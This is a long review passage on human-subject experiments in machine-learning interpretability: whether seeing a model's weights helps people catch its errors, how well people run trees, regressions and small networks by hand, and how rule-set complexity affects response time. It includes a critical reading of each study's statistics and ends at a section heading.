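To separate the two causes, the researchers removed the guessing step and warned some participants. They recruited 800 new people, paid them $1.00 each and gave everyone the two-feature model. They randomly assigned about 200 people to each of four groups, which differed in whether people saw the model's weights and whether they received the warning.

After five practice apartments, participants priced five ordinary ones, then apartment 12 and the invented 350-square-foot apartment in random order, with another ordinary apartment between them. In the warning groups, participants were told in red text above each odd apartment that its combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, and were asked in red text below to take this into consideration.

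The researchers also changed how they measured corrections. They subtracted the model's prediction from the participant's estimate and kept the sign, so an estimate above an inflated prediction no longer counted as a correction. These were the results:

| Comparison | Apartment 12 | 350-square-foot apartment |
|---|---|---|
| Warning against no warning | Larger corrections with the warning (t(791) = −4.72, p < 0.001) | Larger corrections with the warning (t(795) = −5.00, p < 0.001) |
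| Open against hidden, no warning | Smaller corrections with the open model (t(393) = −3.65, p < 0.001) | Smaller corrections with the open model (t(395) = −3.51, p < 0.001) |
| Open against hidden, with warning | No significant difference (t(401) = −0.004, p = 0.996) | No significant difference (t(394) = −1.64, p = 0.101) |

Without a warning, people with the open model again corrected its mistakes less, even though they had made no guess of their own. The effect therefore doesn't require anchoring on one's own guess, though anchoring may have added to it in the first two experiments. Fatigue is also an unlikely cause, since the odd apartments now came after five ordinary ones instead of ten.

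The warning clearly helped people correct the model. There is good evidence that it also removed the disadvantage of openness for apartment 12, where the gap between the open and hidden groups fell to almost nothing, but the evidence is weaker for the smaller apartment. A gap can stop being statistically significant without changing much, and the researchers did not report a direct test of the change. If the comparisons with and without the warning were about equally precise, the gap shrank by about 2.6 standard errors for apartment 12 but only 1.3 for the smaller apartment, and the smaller change could easily be due to chance.

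### Overload or something else

The researchers took these results as support for overload, with the weights distracting people from the odd layout and the warning restoring their attention to it. But they used the warning both to point out the layout and to ask people to allow for it, which hinted that the displayed price might be wrong. Someone who had already noticed the three bathrooms but believed the formula might have responded to the warning in the same way.

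General trust in open models does not explain the pattern well. In the first experiment, people with open models followed the predictions for ordinary apartments slightly less closely than people with hidden models, yet they followed the bad prediction for apartment 12 more closely. In the third, people with open models gave the model's advice more weight on ordinary apartments but were no worse at correcting its predictions for the odd ones. If they had simply trusted a visible formula more, they would have followed it more closely in all these cases.

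A narrower version of the trust account is harder to rule out. The open display shows where the high price comes from, since three bathrooms at $350,000 each add up to more than a million dollars. Someone who would have doubted a prediction of $1.5 million shown alone could accept it after seeing this. The two-feature formula may also have drawn attention towards bathrooms and floor area and away from bedrooms, which it does not use. In that case, people would have missed the odd combination because they were looking at the wrong numbers, even if there were not too many numbers to take in.

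The size of the display is also a problem for the overload explanation. The open two-feature model added only two weights and a fixed adjustment to what everyone saw, while the open eight-feature model added many more numbers. If the amount of information were the main problem, the eight-feature group should have been the worst at correcting apartment 12. But in both of the first two experiments, the open two-feature group's average estimate came closest to the model's inflated prediction. Anchoring could explain this, because that group was the best at guessing what the model would predict. The eight-feature group may also have doubted its model more because its weights looked odd.

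The fourth experiment could not settle this, because the researchers left out the eight-feature model. They explained that the number of features had not seemed to strongly affect people's ability to correct mistakes. But their tables for the third experiment show a clear effect of the number of features on deviation for apartment 12 (F(1, 798) = 10.26, p = 0.001). The effect is roughly $44,000, larger than that of openness in the first experiment. Overload should be worst with the open eight-feature model, so a warning would have been most informative there.

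Another explanation is that checking takes effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that when both a task and its explanation take effort, people may accept a prediction without checking it carefully. The apartment participants received a fixed fee, so those with an open model had little reason to examine the layout as well as read the weights. A warning would help here too, because participants would not have to do the checking themselves.

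The finding that seeing how a model works can make people worse at correcting it is better supported than any explanation of why. The effect appeared in three of the four experiments, each with new participants, and the other experiment used a different procedure. However, the model overpriced all three unusual apartments because of the same flaw. People might do better with a flaw they could see in the formula, such as a weight with an obviously wrong sign.

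Another experiment could distinguish between the explanations by adding irrelevant numbers to the hidden model's display. If these made people miss as many mistakes as the real weights did, overload would be the likely cause. If only the real weights had this effect, people were probably accepting the formula's reasons. The experimenters could also ask participants afterwards how many bedrooms the apartment had, since people who had overlooked the layout should do badly.

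### Warning people about unusual cases

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases and alert the user. Their fourth experiment is encouraging, but it tested an ideal version of such alerts. The researchers had invented the odd apartments, so they knew which ones to flag, and they wrote a warning that named the exact problem. Real software would miss some unusual cases and flag some harmless ones, and people who saw many false alarms might start to ignore the warnings.

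An alert of this kind also detects unusual inputs rather than mistakes. The apartment that sold for $2.53 million had an ordinary layout and probably would not have triggered an outlier alert, but the model's error on it was about as large in dollars as its error on apartment 11.

A good alert would make people adjust a model's predictions more for unusual cases but not for ordinary ones. DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues hypothesize in *Warnings and Endorsements* that people adjust by amounts that are too similar in both kinds of case. For example, someone who takes $100,000 off every price will make some good predictions worse and barely improve the one for apartment 12. The hypotheses in the fourth apartment experiment concerned only the unusual apartments, so the larger corrections to those apartments' prices do not establish that people left good predictions alone.

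### Estimating first

Another proposal is to ask people for their own estimate before they see the prediction, or even the model, so that they have to look at the case itself. The third apartment experiment gives this some support, since the disadvantage of openness disappeared when people estimated first. In an early draft, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also wrote that people with open models corrected the mistakes better than in the first two experiments. But they did not randomly assign whether people estimated first, and they also removed the guessing step, so either change could be responsible.

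Studies of other tasks have compared the two orders more directly. *Who Goes First?* (2022) describes an experiment where people diagnosed animals from medical images with the help of an AI system, which marked each finding as present or absent and gave a confidence score. Some participants saw the AI's output from the start, and others only after making a provisional diagnosis. Those who saw it from the start were more likely to anchor on it, though hardly so for critical or life-threatening findings.

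Participants who estimated first rarely changed their diagnosis when the system disagreed. This protects people from a system's mistakes but also stops them from using it to correct their own. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports the same trade-off in its review of earlier studies. Judging first reduced over-reliance on wrong advice, but experts who judged first made less use of advice that was more accurate than they were. However, the review also mentions participants who were 65% more likely to revise their answers when they had judged first.

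People were already losing accuracy on apartment prices by straying from the model's good predictions, so estimating first would do harm if it made them stray further. The third experiment showed no sign of this. On ordinary apartments, people who had estimated first ended up closer to the model than people in the first experiment did, although this compares separate experiments.

Timing may be part of the reason. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) warns that people may be less inclined to follow an AI prediction if they have just stated their own decision. Its participants therefore worked through all the cases alone before seeing them again with the AI's help. The third apartment experiment had the same structure. A gap between the two judgements may let people study a case closely without becoming too attached to their first answer,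 but neither experiment compared a long gap with a short one.

### Showing the weights on request

The last proposal is to hide a model's weights until the user asks for them. People would see fewer numbers while pricing an apartment but could still inspect the model, as the researchers did when they found the bathroom problem. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not test this proposal. A person already suspicious of a $1.5 million price could open the formula and see that the model adds $350,000 for each bathroom, but someone who has not noticed the apartment's layout would have no reason to look. Hiding the weights might still help that person notice the layout, but only if seeing the weights would have prevented it, through overload or in some other way.

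## Running decision trees, logistic regressions and small neural networks by hand

Every model in the apartment experiments was a linear formula. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Friedler, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to run models by hand to compare decision trees, logistic regressions and small neural networks. All the models were open and had few features, so any large difference in difficulty had to come from something else. A shorter workshop version lists the same four researchers in a different order, as Slack, Friedler and colleagues.

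Friedler and colleagues call a model locally interpretable if people can check its output for a single case and work out whether small changes to that case would alter the output. They had in mind a defence lawyer whose client has received a risk score. The lawyer might want to check that the score was calculated correctly, and to find out whether the client would have scored differently if they had been of another race or sex.

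### Three models of the same data

The researchers invented their data and named the features with letters so that nobody could use knowledge of the subject. They drew 10,000 points whose features were whole numbers, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 100. They then picked one feature at random and labelled each point "no" if that feature was negative and "yes" otherwise. For three of the four datasets, they also rotated the points, so the label depended on all the features together. According to the paper, the rotated datasets had two, four and eight features, but the regression worksheet it reproduces has five, so one of these figures is probably wrong. The unrotated dataset had two features.

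The researchers trained a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network on each dataset. All were at least 99% accurate on new points, so the three models for each dataset used the same features and gave almost the same answers.

The tree was shown as a flow chart. Each question in the tree covers one feature, so a single question should be enough for the unrotated data. Rotation slants the boundary between "yes" and "no", and the tree has to approximate it with a staircase of many small steps. The paper's sample tree uses only two features, but one of its paths has ten questions.

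Logistic regression is a linear model with a last step that turns the total into a probability. Participants filled in a worksheet, multiplying each feature by its weight, adding up the results and then calculating

1 / (1 + 2.7^(−total))

They could paste this into Google and were to answer "yes" if the result was above 0.5. (The 2.7 is the constant e, rounded.) The result is above 0.5 exactly when the total is above zero, so anyone who knew this could have skipped the last step.

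A neural network chains many such sums together. It calculates several totals from the features, replaces any negative total with zero, and uses the results as the inputs to another set of sums. The paper reproduces a worksheet for a network with two features, a = −85 and b = −17:

| Worksheet page | Sum | Total | Value carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f = −2.42a + 0b + 0.84 | 206.54 | 206.54 |
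| 1 | g = −0.21a + 0.05b − 0.58 | 16.42 | 16.42 |
| 1 | h = 1.32a + 0.06b + 0.31 | −112.91 | 0 |
| 2 | j = 0f + 0g + 0h − 0.83 | −0.83 | 0 |
| 2 | k = −1.02f − 0.89g + 0.81h + 4.09 | −221.19 | 0 |
| 2 | l = −0.39f − 0.23g + 0.31h − 0.73 | −85.06 | 0 |
| 3 | Final total = 0j + 2k + 0.57l − 4.78 | −4.78 | – |

The last formula turns −4.78 into about 0.009, so the answer is "no".

This worksheet doesn't match the paper's description of the network. Both versions of the paper describe one hidden layer of three nodes, meaning one set of three intermediate sums between the features and the final total. The worksheet has two such sets, the first labelled f, g and h and the second j, k and l. The worksheet is probably the better guide because it is a copy of what participants saw. With two features, a network with one hidden layer requires nine multiplications and one with two hidden layers requires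 eighteen, while the logistic regression requires two. The discrepancy doesn't affect the counts of right answers, but people who used the network probably did about twice as much arithmetic as the paper's description implies.

### The two tasks

Friedler and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, an online service for finding research volunteers, and paid them $3.50 each. All had at least a high school education. Each person worked with one tree, one regression and one network in random order, and each of the three models was trained on a different dataset.

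For each model, participants first worked out its answer for a given input, which is called forward simulation. The researchers then changed one feature, usually by a small amount, and asked for the model's new answer. In the network example, they lowered the feature a from −85 to −89. This second task is the form of counterfactual simulation that Hase and Bansal used.

Because people can answer a yes-or-no question correctly by luck, the researchers balanced the eight pairs of original and changed inputs they prepared for each trained model. The right answer was "yes" for half of the original inputs and half of the changed ones, and the change altered the right answer in half of the pairs. Someone who guessed at random, always answered "yes" or always repeated their answer for the original input could therefore expect to score 50% on the "what if" question. Someone who guessed at random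 on both questions would get both right 25% of the time.

The researchers discarded the first full run of the study because the "what if" page displayed some of the participants' earlier work incorrectly. In the second run, the survey ended early for anyone given either of two inputs for one of the trees, and Prolific replaced those people with others who received different inputs. If the inputs were evenly spread, the lost ones would have made up about 6% of the work on trees. Even if everyone had answered those wrongly, about 72% of people would still have simulated the tree correctly, a higher share than for either of the other models.

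The analysis covers 930 of the 1,000 participants. The other 70 either failed a simple addition question or said they had not answered to the best of their ability. Emails from participants suggest that many who said this had worked hard but doubted their answers, so excluding them may have raised the scores slightly.

### How well people did

| Model | Output correct | "What if" correct | Both correct |
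|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77.1%) | 719 (77.3%) | 594 (63.9%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (63.7%) | 579 (62.3%) | 425 (45.7%) |
| Neural network | 556 (59.8%) | 499 (53.7%) | 337 (36.2%) |

The tree did better than both other models on every measure (p < 0.00000001 in each comparison). The regression did better than the network on the "what if" question (p = 0.003) and on getting both answers right (p < 0.001).

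On plain simulation, though, people did not do significantly better with the regression than with the network. The paper reports a p-value of 1.3, which exceeds 1 because the researchers multiplied every p-value by 28, the number of tests they had considered, to guard against chance findings. The uncorrected value was about 0.046. The test also treats the two models' users as separate groups, although the same people used both. Comparing each person's two results might have detected a smaller difference. The regression may have a slight advantage here, but a large one is unlikely.

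Since half of all random guesses are right, the percentages overstate people's ability. If everyone either knew the answer or guessed at random, 54% would have had to know the tree's answer for 77% to get it right, compared with 27% for the regression and 20% for the network. On the "what if" question, the corresponding figures are 55%, 25% and 7%. These estimates are only a rough guide because participants also made arithmetic mistakes, some of which would have left the yes-or-no answer unchanged.

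Friedler and colleagues concluded that trees and logistic regressions are locally interpretable and that neural networks are not. People did significantly better than 50% on both tasks with the first two, but not on the "what if" question with the network. Beating 50% is a low standard for a model that a lawyer might use to check a client's score. Fewer than half of the participants answered both questions about the regression correctly, even with a worksheet that set out every step.

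### Counting operations

The researchers proposed estimating how hard a model is for a person to run by counting its operations, the basic steps a computer performs to produce one prediction. This operation count avoids having to recruit people each time. Lipton had noted that even a large model may need little work for one prediction, and the count measures that work.

To get the count, they rewrote the prediction programs in plain Python and recorded each operation as it ran. At every question in a tree, the program looks up a value, checks whether it has reached a leaf, and makes a comparison. That is three operations per question. In the sample tree, an answer five questions deep takes 17 operations and one ten questions deep takes 32. Both totals fit a simple formula:

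operations = 3 × depth + 2

The extra two presumably come from checking and reading the leaf. The same tree can therefore be easy to run for one input and fairly hard for another, even with the same features and total size.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would take longer and make more mistakes as the number of operations rose. People did take longer, most clearly for simulation, which is unsurprising because the worksheets made them carry out the steps one by one. Accuracy clearly fell only for trees. The researchers found no clear trend for regressions and networks, so the statement in the paper's abstract that accuracy falls as operations increase is too general.

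The study tested the operation count much better on trees than on the other models. A tree's count depends on which path the input takes, so the researchers could compare many different counts. A given regression or network performs the same number of operations for every input. The study used four datasets, two of which had the same number of features, so each of these two model types probably had only three distinct counts. The regressions' counts also did not overlap with the networks', which makes it hard to tell whether people did worse with networks because of the extra steps or because of something else about networks.

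The count also treats all steps as equally hard. Checking whether −64 is less than 12 is one operation, and so is multiplying −85 by −2.42, which most people would find much harder. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, tried to measure such differences. They asked 334 people to work out the outputs of mathematical formulas and describe how the formulas behave, and collected 2,672 answers. They then fitted a score based on how often people were right and how confident they felt:

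score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × directly nested non-arithmetic operations

Size counts every variable, constant and operation. Non-arithmetic operations include sines, cosines and square roots. The formulas 3x + 2 and sin(cos(x)) both have two operations, but the first scores about 77 and the second about 66. The scoring equation accounts for only about half of the variation in people's scores, and many of the respondents were students or academics, so the exact penalties may not apply to other people. Still, counting operations without considering their type leaves out some of the difficulty.

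Researchers are still looking for measures that don't require experiments on people. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) uses the time and memory a computer needs to run a model, which is similar to the operation count. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer questions about printed models. It scored about the same on linear regression (69%) and a small tree (66%), so the tree's large lead among people may not carry over to other readers and tasks.

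### Steps, layout and understanding

People found some of these models much harder than others, although every model was open and none had more than eight features. The number of features and the visibility of the weights are therefore not enough to tell how hard a model will be to run. The number of steps clearly matters within trees, but it can't be the whole explanation, because people did better with trees overall even though a two-feature regression takes only a few sums and a tree for the same data may require answering ten questions.

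Part of the tree's lead may come from the easiest dataset. If a quarter of the participants had the tree that needed only one question, and all of them simulated it correctly, the rest must have scored about 69%. That is still higher than the regression's average of 64%, which also includes the easy dataset, but the lead would be much smaller on the harder data.

The difference in layout is a more serious problem for the comparison. With a tree, people followed lines on a diagram. With the other two models, they typed numbers into boxes, and one mistake could make every later step wrong. The researchers avoided pictures that would give people a higher-level view of a model, and they warn that their results apply to each model together with its presentation. A chart of the regression's boundary might have let people read off the answer, at least with two features. A tree written as a long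 page of nested conditions might have been much harder to follow than the flow chart.

Layout also affected how much work the "what if" question took. With a tree, people could trace the new input through the same diagram, and nearly the same number got it right as had got the original right. With the regression and the network, Slack and colleagues explain, participants could see their earlier answers but did not get a new worksheet. The number of right answers fell by 13 for the regression and by 57 for the network. The missing worksheet may explain some of the network's poor result, although a new one would also have meant repeating three pages of arithmetic.

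The researchers kept the problem simple enough for logistic regression to solve, so the network's extra layers added almost no accuracy. In practice, people tend to use networks for problems that simpler models handle badly. Those networks are much larger than this one, so the study probably understates how hard it would be to run one of them by hand.

The network's worksheet listed what to multiply and add, which may be why about 60% of people got the network's output right. Someone who understood how the layers fit together could have answered the "what if" question without redoing any of the multiplications. When a falls from −85 to −89 in the network above, f and g rise and h stays at zero. Both f and g have negative weights in the sums for k and l, so those sums become even more negative, and k and l stay at zero. Since j does not change either, the answer must still be "no".

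## Which kinds of complexity make a rule set hard to use

Friedler and colleagues' operation count treats every step as equally hard, and a penalty on the number of rules treats every rule as equally hard. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, tested how far different kinds of complexity differ. They took one type of model, the decision set, made it more complex in several ways, and measured how much longer people needed to use it. Several of the same researchers had already run similar experiments with a single kind of question, which Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) reported in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*

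### Meals and medicines for aliens

The researchers told participants that a machine learning system had studied a group of aliens. In three of the six experiments, the system had learned which foods each alien liked in different circumstances, such as at the weekend or when laughing. In the other three, it had learned which drugs suited each alien's symptoms. The researchers chose meals as a low-risk subject and medicines as a high-risk one.

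Nobody has prior knowledge of what aliens eat. If the rules had been about human patients, someone with medical knowledge could have chosen the right drug without reading them, or refused to believe a rule that looked wrong, as people may have done with the odd weights in the apartment experiments. Each question also involved a new alien, to discourage participants from applying what they had learned about the last one. But participants had no way to tell whether a rule was bad, so the experiments measure how well people can follow a model, not how well they can catch its mistakes.

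Here is an invented decision set in the same style:

- laughing and sunny → vegetables and grains
- laughing and rainy → fruit and grains
- grumpy and weekend → dairy or spices

A list next to the rules explains that rice is a grain, carrots are vegetables and apples are fruit. Suppose the alien is laughing on a rainy weekend. Participants answered three kinds of question:

- **Simulation:** What should the system recommend? The second rule applies, so the answer is fruit and grains.
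- **Verification:** Would rice and carrots satisfy the alien? No, because the meal has no fruit.
- **Counterfactual:** Would that answer change if it were sunny instead of rainy? Yes. The first rule would apply, and rice and carrots would satisfy it.

The counterfactual question requires a person to work out two answers and compare them. People took about 9 to 21 seconds longer on it than on the simulation question, depending on the experiment, and got it wrong more often. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) reports a similar gap for systems that recommend things to groups. Participants averaged 112 to 114 seconds on a counterfactual question and 48 to 59 seconds on a simulation question.

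Lage and colleagues recruited 150 people for each experiment through Amazon Mechanical Turk, 900 in all, and paid them $3 each. After a tutorial, participants answered three practice questions, one of each kind, and those who made a mistake tried another three. The researchers excluded everyone who never got a full set right, and six people who spent more than five minutes on one question. The analysis covered the remaining 367 people, 52 to 70 per experiment.

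Some of the people excluded from the 2019 results were probably rushing to get paid, but the researchers also thought the tasks were hard for lay people. The 2018 experiments trained people only on verification, and the analysis included 452 of 600 participants. The 2019 results therefore come from people who could already use a decision set, and we can learn little from them about the majority who could not after a short tutorial.

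### Size, concepts and repetition

Each participant took part in one experiment, which varied one of three kinds of complexity.

The first was size. The decision sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and each output had 2 or 5 terms ("fruit and grains" has two). The researchers lengthened the outputs rather than the conditions because people could scan the conditions for the words they needed but had to read the whole output.

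The second was the number of cognitive chunks, the researchers' name for intermediate concepts made out of several inputs. In an example from Narayanan and colleagues, an alien that is checking the news or coughing counts as "windy". A decision set can define this concept on a line of its own and then use the name:

- checking the news or coughing → windy
- windy and weekend → fruit and grains

It can also leave the concept unnamed and write it out wherever it applies:

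- (checking the news or coughing) and weekend → fruit and grains

The decision sets had 1, 3 or 5 chunks, either all named or all unnamed. The researchers expected people to be faster with named chunks.

The third was repetition, the number of times that conditions true of the alien appeared in the rules. This ranged from 2 to 5. In the invented set above, "laughing" appears twice, so a reader has to check two rules.

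The researchers wrote one decision set by hand for each combination and used the same logical structures for meals and medicines. Results that agree across the two topics probably do not depend on the wording or the apparent stakes. But if a ten-line set was awkwardly built, it was awkward in both topics, so agreement is weaker evidence that the results apply to other decision sets.

### The cost in seconds

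Lage and colleagues estimated how much each change added to the time people took to answer correctly, averaging over the three kinds of question:

| Change to the decision set | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more cognitive chunk | +6.0 s (p < 0.0001) | +5.9 s (p < 0.0001) |
| One more line | +1.2 s (p < 0.0001) | +1.0 s (p = 0.003) |
| One more output term | +2.4 s (p < 0.0001) | +1.6 s (p = 0.038) |
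| One more repetition | +1.9 s (p = 0.25) | +0.9 s (p = 0.46) |
| Leaving chunks unnamed | −13.0 s (p < 0.0001) | −7.9 s (p = 0.0005) |

Increasing the number of chunks from one to five added about 24 seconds. Increasing the number of lines from two to ten added only 8 or 9 seconds, and increasing the number of output terms from two to five added 5 to 7.

The researchers corrected for the 66 tests in their table, so a p-value has to be below about 0.0008 to count as significant. By this standard, the number of lines and the number of output terms significantly affected how long people took for medicines but not for meals. The text of the paper and the researchers' technical report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), both reverse this. A 2018 workshop version confirms that the table is right, since it covers only the meal experiments and its numbers match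 the meals column. The text also swaps medicines and meals in other places, for instance when it reports where people found unnamed chunks easier. The mix-up makes little practical difference, because the estimates of how much time each extra line adds differ between medicines and meals by less than the uncertainty in either. There is therefore no good reason to think that size matters only for medicines.

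The researchers ranked chunks as the most burdensome kind of complexity, then size, then repetition. The gap between chunks and lines arises partly because they designed the decision sets so that people needed every chunk to reach the answer, but could abandon an ordinary line as soon as one of its conditions failed. They also had each observation appear three times, however many lines there were. Longer rule sets in practice would probably repeat their inputs more, and so might take more time per line. Narayanan and colleagues, who used only verification questions, had found that each line added 3.3 to 3.8 seconds, about three times as much as in this study.

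The ranking also compares people who took part in different experiments. The researchers ran these one after another rather than assigning people to them at random. They justified this by saying they made no direct comparisons between experiments, but the ranking is such a comparison. Chunks slowed people down so much more than lines did that differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Repetition's place in the ranking is less certain. The published figures are compatible with each repetition adding up to about 5 seconds for medicines and 3 for meals, which would be more than a line adds. Narayanan and colleagues had earlier estimated 2.1 seconds (p = 0.02) and 2.4 seconds (p = 0.0007). Repetition probably slows people down somewhat, and the later experiments were too imprecise to show it.

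### Why named concepts were slower

People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the chunks had names, and 12 to 15 seconds longer in the 2018 experiments. This is surprising because programmers usually name a repeated condition to make code easier to read.

The named versions had an extra line for each definition, three on average. At the 2019 rate of about a second per line, these lines explain only 3 or 4 seconds of the extra time, although definitions may have taken longer than other lines because people could not skip them as they could skip irrelevant rules. Lage and colleagues suggest that the definitions made the rules harder to scan, or that people would rather work through one long line than two short ones. Each name also appeared only twice in a decision set, so readers had little chance to benefit from learning it.

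George Miller offered a reason to expect this in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). He described a "chunk" as a familiar unit that people need a lot of practice to form. A beginner at telegraphy hears each dot and dash separately, then learns to hear letters, and later whole words.

Miller describes an experiment in which Sidney Smith taught people to group strings of ones and zeros and rename each group, so that 101 became 5, for example. After five or ten minutes of study, they could remember longer strings, but the gain was smaller than Smith had expected. Miller concluded that the renaming has to be almost automatic, or people lose part of the next group while still working out the last one. Smith then drilled himself until he could repeat about 40 ones and zeros in a row.

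The participants in the alien experiments had no such practice, because each question came with new definitions, and "windy" has no obvious connection to coughing. A named concept was one more thing to look up, not yet a chunk in Miller's sense. A doctor who reads "fever" instead of "temperature above 38°C" has nothing to look up. Lage and colleagues mention that Schmid and colleagues found in 2016 that intermediate concepts sometimes made simulation faster when people recognized them. They propose testing whether names become more useful when the concept is familiar or appears more often. Until someone does, the result is a reason to avoid unfamiliar names that a reader will use only once or twice, but not to avoid names altogether.

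### Slower, but not clearly less accurate

None of the three kinds of complexity had a significant effect on how often people answered correctly. The researchers think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people could take longer over hard questions instead of getting them wrong. Their pilot studies support this. When they set a time limit or asked for quick answers, accuracy was much lower, because people would rather guess than run out of time. A loan officer with a queue of applicants may face time pressure more like that in the pilot studies than in the main experiments.

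The researchers had also removed the people who made mistakes in practice, which left less room for complexity to cause errors. Accuracy still fell as outputs got longer in both subjects (p = 0.011 for medicines and 0.077 for meals), though neither result survives the correction for multiple tests. In the 2018 experiments, people were slightly less accurate with more lines (p = 0.0001 for medicines and 0.004 for meals) but slightly more accurate with more chunks (p = 0.0004 and 0.04). Narayanan and colleagues speculate that some kinds of complexity make people slow down and think more carefully. If so, the kinds of complexity that slow people down most don't always cause the most mistakes.

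Participants also rated how hard each decision set was to use, on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings mostly followed the same pattern as the response times. An extra chunk added about 0.2 points, an extra output term 0.12 and an extra line 0.05. All three effects were significant for both meals and medicines. Lage and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes use such ratings as an easier substitute for timing people. But they point out that people on Mechanical Turk earn more per hour if they finish sooner, so participants may have disliked slow questions for that reason alone.

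Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, found a similar split between accuracy and perceived difficulty. They showed 36 people, mostly finance professionals and AI researchers, models for predicting loan defaults and fraud, each as an equation and in three simplified versions. With every version, 92% to 100% of answers correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction, yet people rated the simplified versions easier to understand than the equation. Nearly everyone could answer this question in any format because it was easier than working out a model's whole output. An experiment that measures only accuracy can miss a difference in effort if the questions are easy or people have plenty of time.

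### Working memory and rules that stay on the screen

Designers sometimes justify keeping a model small by appealing to limits on working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. Miller's paper is the usual source for a limit of about seven items. He reported that people could repeat about nine ones and zeros or about five short words, although the words carried far more information. He concluded that the limit applies to the number of chunks, however much information each contains. But he suspected it was a coincidence that the number seven appeared in different kinds of experiment.

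Later estimates of working memory capacity differ. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) describes a long disagreement between Nelson Cowan, who puts the limit at about four chunks, and Juan Pascual-Leone, who puts it closer to seven. Pascual-Leone objected that Cowan counted only the items and left out the attention people need for the procedure they are carrying out. Cowan replied that the higher figure could come from tasks that give people time to rehearse or group what they see. Morra and colleagues found that estimates from the tasks each side prefers differed by about one unit, and they think the procedure takes up that unit in Cowan's task. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* cites experiments in which people remembered about three chunks when they could not silently rehearse them.

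These estimates don't set a maximum number of rules. People in the alien experiments answered accurately with ten lines of rules, more than any of the estimates, because the rules stayed on the screen. They only had to remember what they needed for the next step and could look back for the rest.

Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating Memory Use*, measured how much people choose to remember when they can look back at the material. Participants copied a pattern of six bars and could look at it as often as they liked. They placed an average of 1.4 bars per look, or 1.6 when looking back took more effort. People seem to prefer looking again to remembering as much as they can. This fits the results for decision sets, where extra complexity reliably slowed people down but did not clearly cause mistakes.

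Memory limits probably matter more when people have to use a model without seeing it, as a nurse might with a rule for deciding which patients to treat first. The alien experiments did not test this.

### What a sparsity penalty should count

Lakkaraju and colleagues' method for learning decision sets penalizes the number of rules, their length, and how much they overlap. Researchers still use similar measures. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025), for example, records the number of rules, the size of the largest rule, and how many pairs of rules with different predictions overlap. Lage and colleagues argue that designers should worry less about overlap and more about length and new concepts.

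A penalty on the number of rules can favour a model that takes longer to use. Suppose a designer can choose between ten rules that use only the original inputs and five rules that depend on two intermediate concepts. The penalty would favour the five rules. At the rates from the meal experiments, though, five fewer lines would save a reader about 5 seconds and the two concepts would add about 12, so the ten rules would be about 7 seconds faster to use. This calculation is rough because it assumes that effects measured in separate experiments add up.

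*Incremental XAI* (2024) describes COGAM, a method that counts the visual chunks in a model's line charts. It weighs that count against accuracy and replaces some curves with simpler ones.

The case for ignoring overlap is weaker. Lage and colleagues treat reducing overlap as equivalent to reducing repetition, but rules can repeat a term without overlapping. In the invented decision set above, "laughing" appears in two rules that do not overlap, provided it is never sunny and rainy at once. Overlapping rules can also conflict, and the reader then needs to know how the conflict is resolved. A designer may therefore want to penalize conflicting rules even if repeated words slow readers very little.

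Knowing exactly how much time each feature adds for users matters most when removing features would make a model less accurate. Sometimes removing them barely affects accuracy. Lumadjeng and colleagues cut an equation for predicting loan defaults from 42 features to about seven, and its score for picking out defaulters fell only from 0.886 to 0.885, where 1 is perfect. In such cases, a designer can remove most of the features without measuring the time each one adds.

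For harder choices, designers would need to know how much difficulty an extra condition adds, such as "and under 25" in a rule about income. Models for loans or diagnoses usually have short outputs, so their rules differ mainly in the conditions. Lage and colleagues' pilot studies suggested that the kinds of complexity they chose had larger effects than the alternatives, but their main experiments varied the length of the outputs and did not measure how much difficulty a longer condition adds.

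## School and housing workers given open and hidden models

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested 168 people who worked in primary or secondary education and 168 who worked in real estate. These participants could use their knowledge of the subject, unlike the people who ran models by hand or followed rules about aliens, who worked with made-up subjects. Each participant used one interpretable model and one black box. Bell and colleagues hoped to measure how much understanding a public agency gives up when it chooses a black box, and how much accuracy it gains.

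### Two public decisions and four displays

The education models predicted whether a student would fail the final year of high school, so that a school could offer tutoring. The researchers trained them on 1,044 records of Portuguese students. The housing models predicted whether a house would sell for at least $645,000, so that a tax office could decide which houses to inspect. The researchers trained them on data on 21,613 houses in King County, Washington. They assumed that each agency had the resources to act on a quarter of its cases.

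The interpretable model was either a decision tree, shown as a diagram, or a linear regression, shown as a formula with a cut-off for answering "yes". The black box was a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees. Some participants saw it without any explanation of individual predictions, and others saw it with a SHAP chart. SHAP is a post-hoc explanation that takes the difference between a model's prediction for one case and its average prediction, and divides it among the features. Each feature's share is how much the expected prediction changes when that feature's value is revealed, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed.

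All four displays also came with an overview of the model that included its global feature importance, a measure of how much each feature affects the model's predictions across all cases.

Participants did two tasks with each model. In the first, a forward simulation with a yes-or-no answer, they read the profile of one student or house and predicted how the model would classify it. In the second, they saw another profile with the model's output and chose which of five features was most important to the model overall. They then rated, on five-point scales, how well they understood the model and how confusing they found it. Answering all the questions for both models took an average of about nine minutes in education and ten in housing.

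### Anticipating the output

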